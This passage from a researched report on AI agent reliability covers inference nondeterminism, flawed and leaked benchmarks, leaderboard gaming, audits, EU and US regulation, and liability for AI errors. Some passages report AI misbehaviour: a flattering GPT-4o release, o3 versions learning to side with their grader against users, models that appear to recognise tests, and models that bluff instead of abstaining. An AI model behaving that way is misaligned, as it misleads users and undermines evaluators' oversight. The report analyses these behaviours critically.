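Rounding errors are tiny and matter mainly when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of chip and found that they significantly affected tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1. But one changed token can affect everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small early differences can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer. Agents add more steps where runs can diverge. In *The Token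 Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a support agent that receives the same message three times. It asks a question on one run, looks up the account on another, and passes the case to a person on the third.

Engineers can remove the rounding effect if they accept slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for the one from Thinking Machines Lab. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable reply, but the server had to use the slower method for all of them, and its output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly use repeatable processing for debugging. A provider that sells faster, less repeatable service is therefore choosing to accept this part of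 the variation.

Agents also fail for reasons outside the model. Web pages change between runs, databases get new entries and connections time out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what an agent's tools return so that engineers can replay a run exactly. Replays help them diagnose failures, but a deployed agent still has to deal with live data.

A deployer can also limit what the variation affects. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a business process can be predictable even if the model calls inside it are not. For example, an airline could let the agent talk to the passenger and collect the booking details, but leave the refund decision to an ordinary program that applies the policy. The agent's wording would still vary from run to run, but passengers with the same details would get the same refund.

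Repeatability alone doesn't make an agent correct. If an agent completes a task on 60% of its runs, removing all variation will make it either always succeed or always fail, and outcome consistency is 1 in both cases. A passenger who words the request differently also gives the model a new input, which may lead to a different result.

### Neglected or hard to fix?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency and discrimination may not have improved because developers haven't trained for them yet, or because they are harder to improve. Calibration and safety did get better, which suggests to the researchers that developers worked on those deliberately, but the researchers can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret. Higher accuracy could have produced most of the calibration gains on τ-bench, so those gains are weaker evidence of deliberate work than they seem.

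Neglect by developers probably explains poor discrimination better than it explains inconsistency. A developer who rewards a model for completing tasks already has a reason to turn a 60% success rate into 100%, which would make the agent consistent. Developers are therefore unlikely to have ignored consistency altogether, and slow progress on it suggests a real difficulty. Progress was also slowest on GAIA, where agents have to work with the open web. But rewarding success alone doesn't train a model to predict which tasks it will fail.

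An experiment could settle whether inconsistency in agents is an inherent limit. Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining on factual questions and measured the result, and someone could do the same with the reward for consistency in agents. Rabanser and colleagues list training directly for reliability as future work. Until someone tries it, the lack of progress is not evidence of an inherent limit.

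### Would a good enough agent need these measures?

One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep making harder tests. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can need very different supervision.

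Their GAIA results partly support both sides. Six agents with accuracies between 26% and 34% had outcome consistencies ranging from 0.58 to 0.82, so accuracy doesn't determine consistency at that level. The four most accurate agents, which answered 68% to 79% of the questions correctly, all had a consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, which fits the objection better. But GPT-5.5, the next most accurate, scored only 0.60, and even a score of 0.84 means mixed results on roughly a sixth to a quarter of the questions.

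How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether anyone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use coding assistants, despite the assistants' mistakes, because a person reviews the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer service agent whose decisions take effect immediately. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

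The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest of which was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. It had no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the study can't show whether the models that now lead on accuracy are also more consistent.

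## How much can better benchmarks change?

When Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers, because binary grading rewards guessing. But deducting points doesn't help much if the answer key is wrong, the model was trained on the questions, or the test measures the wrong thing.

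### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In June 2026 its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and deleted another 12 (42% in total), according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's news digest, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

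Rankings don't always hold up so well. Text-to-SQL benchmarks ask a model to turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that experts found errors in 52.8% of one such benchmark, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the 121 problems they could check in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. These errors put agents in the wrong order.

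Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make a score too high. RVL-CDIP tests whether a model can sort documents into types, and about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must agree with most of the wrong ones, and its real accuracy can't be above about 91%.

Such mistakes spread because benchmark makers reuse each other's data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to labels that later benchmark makers copied unchanged from older datasets.

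Error penalties make an accurate answer key more important. Suppose the key to a 100-question test has ten wrong answers, and a model with perfect knowledge answers all 100 questions correctly. Binary grading gives it 90 points. If each answer marked wrong also loses 9 points, the ten errors in the key take away those 90 points, and the model scores zero, the same as a program that always abstains.

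### Leaked solutions

Developers train models on text from the public internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. The 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose fixes are also public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

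Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so it rejected many working repairs.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that setting and roughly which software version introduced it, so it had probably learned about the change in training.

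OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

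OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, so a pass did not always mean the software worked.

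Keeping benchmark questions secret helps prevent them from leaking into training data and makes leaks easier to detect. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private. When it compared the two sets across 86 models in October 2026, the average net score was only 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If the public questions had leaked into training, scores on them should have been higher.

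### Choosing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request and picks the better of two replies from anonymous models, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

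Part of any score is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with margins that wide, the best copy would beat the average by about 20 points through luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best one raises the score further. For example, two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

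Gaps of this size matter at the top of the leaderboard, where the four leading companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). However, models with more votes have narrower margins of error.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

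### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark can have an error-free answer key and secret questions and still not test the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

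One example is AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models do worse with larger numbers, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how well it will handle them.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Without either, a reader can't tell whether a one-point lead reflects a real difference or chance.

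Even tests of two closely related tasks can give opposite results. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as better at visual reasoning, and researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found it slightly better at identifying when, where and by whom a photo was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where a photo was taken, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025).

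### When the scorer checks the facts

In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) measured how a ranking changes when the scorer checks factual claims. They gave 230 financial questions from real users to 18 systems, each combining a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The questions had no answer key, so a language model first scored each reply against a checklist for that question.

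An automatic auditor then checked each factual claim in the reply. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the system had retrieved supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. One system wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, although the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. Each confirmed error usually took 3, 12 or 25 points off a score out of 100, depending on how badly it damaged the answer.

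| System | Score and rank before the fact check | Score and rank after it | Replies with a hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness | 95.4 (1st) | 87.8 (4th) | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the Codex CLI harness | 89.5 (5th) | 89.2 (1st) | 3.0% |

Financial experts compared pairs of replies without knowing which system had written them. When the two scoring methods ranked a pair in opposite orders, the experts agreed with the fact-checked order 66% of the time and with the original order 20%. The DeepSeek model also wrote and applied the checklists, which could have biased the scores. Zhou and colleagues had an unrelated model mark the same checklists again, and found no clear sign that DeepSeek had favoured its own replies.

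A buyer who relied on the first ranking would have chosen a system that hallucinated in 96 of its 230 replies over one that did so in 7. The new ranking is better, but the two systems' scores still differ by only 1.4 points, with overlapping margins of error, because a reply can lose 12 points for a false figure and still score well. A buyer who can't check every reply therefore needs to see the error rate as well as the rank.

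The right choice also depends on what the buyer can check. The DeepSeek system cost about 6 cents a reply, compared with 31 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took a third of the time, so a firm whose analysts verify every figure might reasonably choose it. Buyers need to know the harness as well as the model, since the same DeepSeek model scored between 71.3 and 88.8 with different harnesses.

### Have better scores changed the models?

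Some benchmark makers have begun to count errors separately since Kalai and colleagues published their preprint in September 2025. Artificial Analysis has gone furthest by including its AA-Omniscience benchmark in its overall index. VentureBeat reported that accuracy and avoiding hallucination each counted for 6.25% of version 4 of the index. In version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis used in November 2026, accuracy counted for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

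The new weights give models less reason to abstain. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest. Under the old weights, answering one more question would raise its expected index score only if it was more than about 71% sure of the answer. Under the new weights, that threshold is 56%. In tests that make up at least 60% of the index, a wrong answer and an honest admission of failure still both score zero.

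Other benchmarks are graded differently. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey gives no credit for a piece of work that contains a serious hallucination, though this version is not part of the index. Epoch AI kept binary grading when it corrected FrontierMath, and it tells models this in the instructions.

Developers report their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main measure of factual accuracy was correct answers minus wrong ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. But reporting a score that penalizes errors doesn't guarantee a more cautious model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower.

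If the new scoring had pushed all developers toward caution, their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience should have fallen together. They did not.

| Company | Late 2025 | During 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | – | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 51% | GPT-5.5: about 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 58% | Claude Fable 5.1: about 73% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 57% |

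The first column comes from VentureBeat. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 are calculated from the accuracy and net scores that Artificial Analysis published for each on *AA-Omniscience*.

Google's rate fell sharply, but Google has not explained how. OpenAI and Anthropic were ranked on the same index, and their rates rose and then fell back to roughly where they began. The new scoring may have influenced Google, but these figures can't establish that.

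Models can also make fewer errors without becoming more cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% of questions right and about 33% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong. Fable 5.1 made fewer errors because it got more questions right, which left fewer to get wrong. But when it lacked the right answer, it guessed more often than Opus 4.5 did. At Opus 4.5's rate of guessing, it would have been wrong on only about 19% of questions.

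Wei and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that changing a score can change a model, but they used the score directly as a training reward. Whether a public leaderboard has a similar effect depends on how companies use it. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for a developer, write that teams often finish with several candidate versions that do well on different tasks, and that a clear lead on an arena-style leaderboard can be the deciding factor in choosing between them. Their account supports the idea that rankings influence releases, but it doesn't establish that accuracy scores have the same influence, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences.

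### When a score becomes a target

A score becomes less informative once developers aim at it, a tendency called Goodhart's law. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely related to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

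Developers could game an error penalty too. AgenticFinBench deducts points only for claims that the evidence contradicts. Training a system on that score might lead it to make vague claims that nobody can check.

Training can also make a model more inclined to please whoever grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

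The experiment suggests a way that error penalties could fail, although it wasn't about abstention and none of these versions was a finished product. A model might learn to say "I don't know" when a grader seems likely to reward that, and still bluff when a user seems to want a confident answer. Researchers have also seen signs that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so caution in a test may not carry over.

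### Why companies hesitate to go first

A company that teaches its model to abstain may look worse than its rivals. In the earlier example, the cautious model scored 60 for accuracy, and the bluffing model scored 70 by guessing where the cautious one abstained. If two competing companies both start with the cautious model and one lets its model guess, that company pulls ahead, and the other has a reason to do the same. They then tie again, at 70, but each model now gives 30 wrong answers per 100 questions.

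Neither company can fix this alone without falling in the rankings, but whoever runs the leaderboard can fix it by penalizing errors for everyone. Changing one leaderboard won't be enough if customers and journalists keep quoting accuracy scores from another.

Google's experience suggests that a developer that goes first may lose less than this example implies. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' overall index despite its caution, until Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which guess far more often, overtook it.

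Customers can also test products themselves. Columbia Journalism Review recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most. Twenty-three journalists at a 2025 workshop identified six such tasks, including summarising and fact-checking. They found it hard to turn these into a common benchmark, because newsrooms work differently and can't always share confidential material. Thorough testing is also expensive, so a small newsroom may have to rely on somebody else's ranking.

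## Do audits make AI systems more reliable?

A newsroom that can't afford to test a chatbot thoroughly might rely on an auditor instead of a leaderboard. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines it against stated criteria. Auditors may run benchmarks, but they can also inspect the developer's records, question its engineers and test the finished product, including its search tool and standing instructions.

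An audit can lower error rates by finding a fault that the developer didn't know about. The auditor needs access to the system, and the developer has to want to fix the fault. Finding a fault isn't always enough. OpenAI, for example, released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite some of its testers' doubts.

Publishing audit results puts pressure on a developer to fix a fault it already knows about. This requires a common standard so that readers can compare companies, and it requires customers or journalists who will react to a bad result. A government can go further and ban the sale of a system until it passes. The government then needs a standard with a pass mark, an auditor who gains nothing from a favourable result, and a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

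The best evidence on whether audits work comes from face-analysis software, factories and hiring tools. No one seems to have run a comparable study of language model audits.

### Naming companies in public

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades study tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Megvii's program, Face++, misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits.

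All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these on the same photographs and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Even a fall of 17.7 points would have halved Face++'s rate. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

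Nobody chose the audited companies at random, and Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two may also have been improving. The three audited companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they could have tuned their programs to those images.

*Saving Face* (2020) removes some of this doubt. It used a different set of photographs, and auditors had publicly tested Amazon by then too. For guessing gender, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates was now only 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

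Outsiders can audit language models in much the same way, since anyone with a paid account can send a model questions and count the wrong answers. But publishing hallucination rates hasn't had the same effect. Of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google has cut its rate sharply. One reason may be that no company could defend an error rate 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, while a company whose model guesses can point out that the model also gets more answers right.

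### Changing who pays the auditor

Publishing audit results helps only if they are accurate. In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

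The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around two cities. For about half of them, picked at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

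Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut that to about 6%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and without that threat more truthful reports might not have reduced emissions.

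Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if a factory can go back to a lenient auditor next year, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks whether the auditor took the measurements.

Governments could copy much of this for AI. Developers could pay into a fund, a regulator could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a chatbot test is easier than repeating a chimney test, because the second team only has to send the questions again. But results can differ by chance. If the first auditor finds 20 wrong answers in 1,000, an equally careful second auditor could easily find 12 or 28, so only large or repeated differences would point to a dishonest auditor.

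Making AI auditors independent of the companies they examine is harder than it was in Gujarat, for two reasons. First, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and probably far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model, so random assignment would often pair the same auditors and developers again. Second, a developer controls who sees a model before its release, so it can punish a harsh auditor by refusing access next time, even if somebody else pays the fee. Auditors paid from a central fund would therefore also need a legal right of access.

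### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require audits of commercial AI hiring tools. An employer that screens applicants with such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't cover accuracy, but it is a useful test of requiring an audit and little else.

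The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

Few employers publish anything. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people's conclusions, so two employers can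 use the same software and have different duties. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a low ratio in an audit report could help a rejected applicant sue.

The published audits have serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several lacked it for more applicants than they included. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

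About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores had nothing to do with the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

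The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that New York State's Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department in charge relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, yet Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

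Even so, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools. That may not have made hiring fairer, because no law requires employers to audit the people who read applications instead. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

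The law also puts its duties on deployers, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor that trains the model and holds the data. Similarly, if a clinic had to audit its chatbot, the auditor could measure how often the chatbot gives patients wrong answers, but couldn't examine how the developer trained it.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

The European Union's AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. General-purpose chatbots are not normally included. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider (usually the developer) must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

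Critics can fairly object that Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" without setting a numerical threshold, whereas Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with a legal limit. The article leaves the details to benchmarks and technical standards, which were not ready in time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

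A single required level of accuracy could hardly suit both a tool that sorts job applications and one that reads X-rays. The duty to declare accuracy partly makes up for the lack of one, because an auditor can check whether the declared figure is true and a hospital can decide whether it is good enough. Even a true figure can mislead, since accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Standards therefore need to specify which figures providers must declare, including error rates.

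Testing also can't verify very low error rates. An auditor who runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. Confirming the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours the same way would take three billion hours without such an error. Auditors of systems that must almost never fail therefore have to examine the design and the developer's working methods as well.

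### Who checks, and when

Companies will assess most of these systems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists uses, including employment and credit, for which the provider follows a procedure called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules on accuracy and other matters, and checks its development process. No outsider takes part, so this is not an audit by the usual definition.

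Among the uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, and even their providers can choose to assess themselves if they follow the official standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already applies to the product, which often involves an outside body.

An outside assessor may still certify only paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, assessors examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A company could have excellent documentation for a model that invents citations. But the annex also requires assessors to run their own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. Assessors also need the documents to tell which tests the company ran and which results it ignored. An assessor who is short of time or wants repeat business,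 though, may stop at the documents.

None of these duties had taken effect by December 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The table lists the new dates alongside the American rules.

| Rule | Applies from | Who checks the system | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring, credit and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | The provider | "Appropriate" accuracy |
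| EU AI Act: biometric systems | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the provider if it follows official standards | "Appropriate" accuracy |
| EU AI Act: AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Depends on the rules for the product | "Appropriate" accuracy |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | An auditor whom the employer hires | None (covers bias only) |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | None |
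| New York State, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mainly the developer | None |

Systems on the EU market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns an old hiring tool to make it more accurate will have to meet all the new requirements.

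### Models that change after the audit

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Developers update language models often, and the flattering version of GPT-4o came from one such update. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether differences between a tool's 2023 and 2024 audits reflected a change in the tool, because the audits gave no version number.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". VDE, a German technical association, explains that changes the provider planned and documented in advance are exempt. This exemption is reasonable for a system that keeps learning in a predictable way, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because a developer who changes the reward for one behaviour may not know in advance what else will change. A new audit for every update would be slow and expensive, but an auditor could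 rerun a fixed set of secret questions on each version and investigate further only if the results changed.

A system can also behave differently during an audit. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the day, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. Some language models show signs of recognising tests. An auditor can make this less likely by using ordinary customer accounts and questions copied from real users. Another option is to check a sample of the answers that customers have already received, which is the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit but would require strict privacy rules.

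### Audits of the leading developers

American states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, but their laws concern disasters more than everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing legal citations. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing these risks, but they don't have to hire any.

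New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to the vendor GLACIS, the law will impose safety and reporting requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The European Union has given its AI Office stronger powers. For the systems it supervises directly, the office can appoint independent auditors, impose fines and order a company to provide access. It can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Because the office appoints the auditors, a developer can't choose a lenient one. The auditors will still need a clearer standard than "appropriate" to judge how often a model is allowed to be wrong.

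Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that US law require outside testing of frontier models. Such a law would reduce everyday errors only if it required testers to measure them, for example by counting false answers to factual questions and checking whether repeated runs of the same task give consistent results.

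## Does legal liability make developers reduce errors?

Someone harmed by an AI system's wrong answer usually has to sue the developer or the company that deployed the system to get compensation, because testing rules don't provide any. A developer that expects to pay for its system's errors has a reason to prevent them, even if no regulator has set an accuracy standard.

### What an error costs the developer

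Suppose customers will use a system 10,000 times. It gives a harmful wrong answer in 1% of uses, and each of those answers costs somebody $50,000. The developer could cut that rate to 0.4% for $2 million, perhaps by adding a database check and training the model to abstain more often. The $2 million includes the value of the right answers that the more cautious system would withhold.

| | Harmful errors | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
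|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without precautions | 100 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| With precautions | 40 | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The precautions cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of harm, so they are worth taking. A developer that has to pay for the harm will take them, but one that nobody can sue saves $2 million by skipping them, unless customers notice the errors and go elsewhere.

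The two main liability rules are strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. To decide whether care was reasonable, American judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. These precautions pass that test, so the developer has a reason to take them under either rule.

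The rules differ in who pays for the remaining $2 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays and will try to add the cost, $200 per use, to the price. Under negligence, the victims of the 40 remaining errors bear the loss. The price is then too low, so people will use the system for trivial purposes that aren't worth the risk.

Strict liability also rewards a developer for finding precautions that no court would have known to require. If its engineers discover a method that prevents 20 more errors for $500,000, the developer saves $1 million in damages under strict liability. It saves nothing under negligence, because a court is unlikely to call a company careless for not using a method that nobody else knows about.

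Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does when few victims sue. Suppose only half of the victims recover their losses. Under strict liability, the precautions save the developer $1.5 million in damages, which is less than they cost, so it skips them. Under negligence, it would pay $2.5 million in damages if it skipped the precautions and nothing if it took them, so it still takes them. In this example, the developer takes precautions under strict liability only if at least two thirds of victims recover their losses, while 40% is enough under negligence.

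That advantage disappears if courts can't tell whether a developer took care. A victim rarely knows what the developer tested or which safer methods it rejected. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the developer took. A missing check would then count against the people who left it out.

Victims may sue the deployer instead of the developer. If a clinic has to pay for its chatbot's errors, it should be willing to pay up to $3 million more for the safer system. That higher price can still give the developer an incentive to reduce errors, but only if the clinic can compare error rates before it buys.

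### Why "inherent" matters in court

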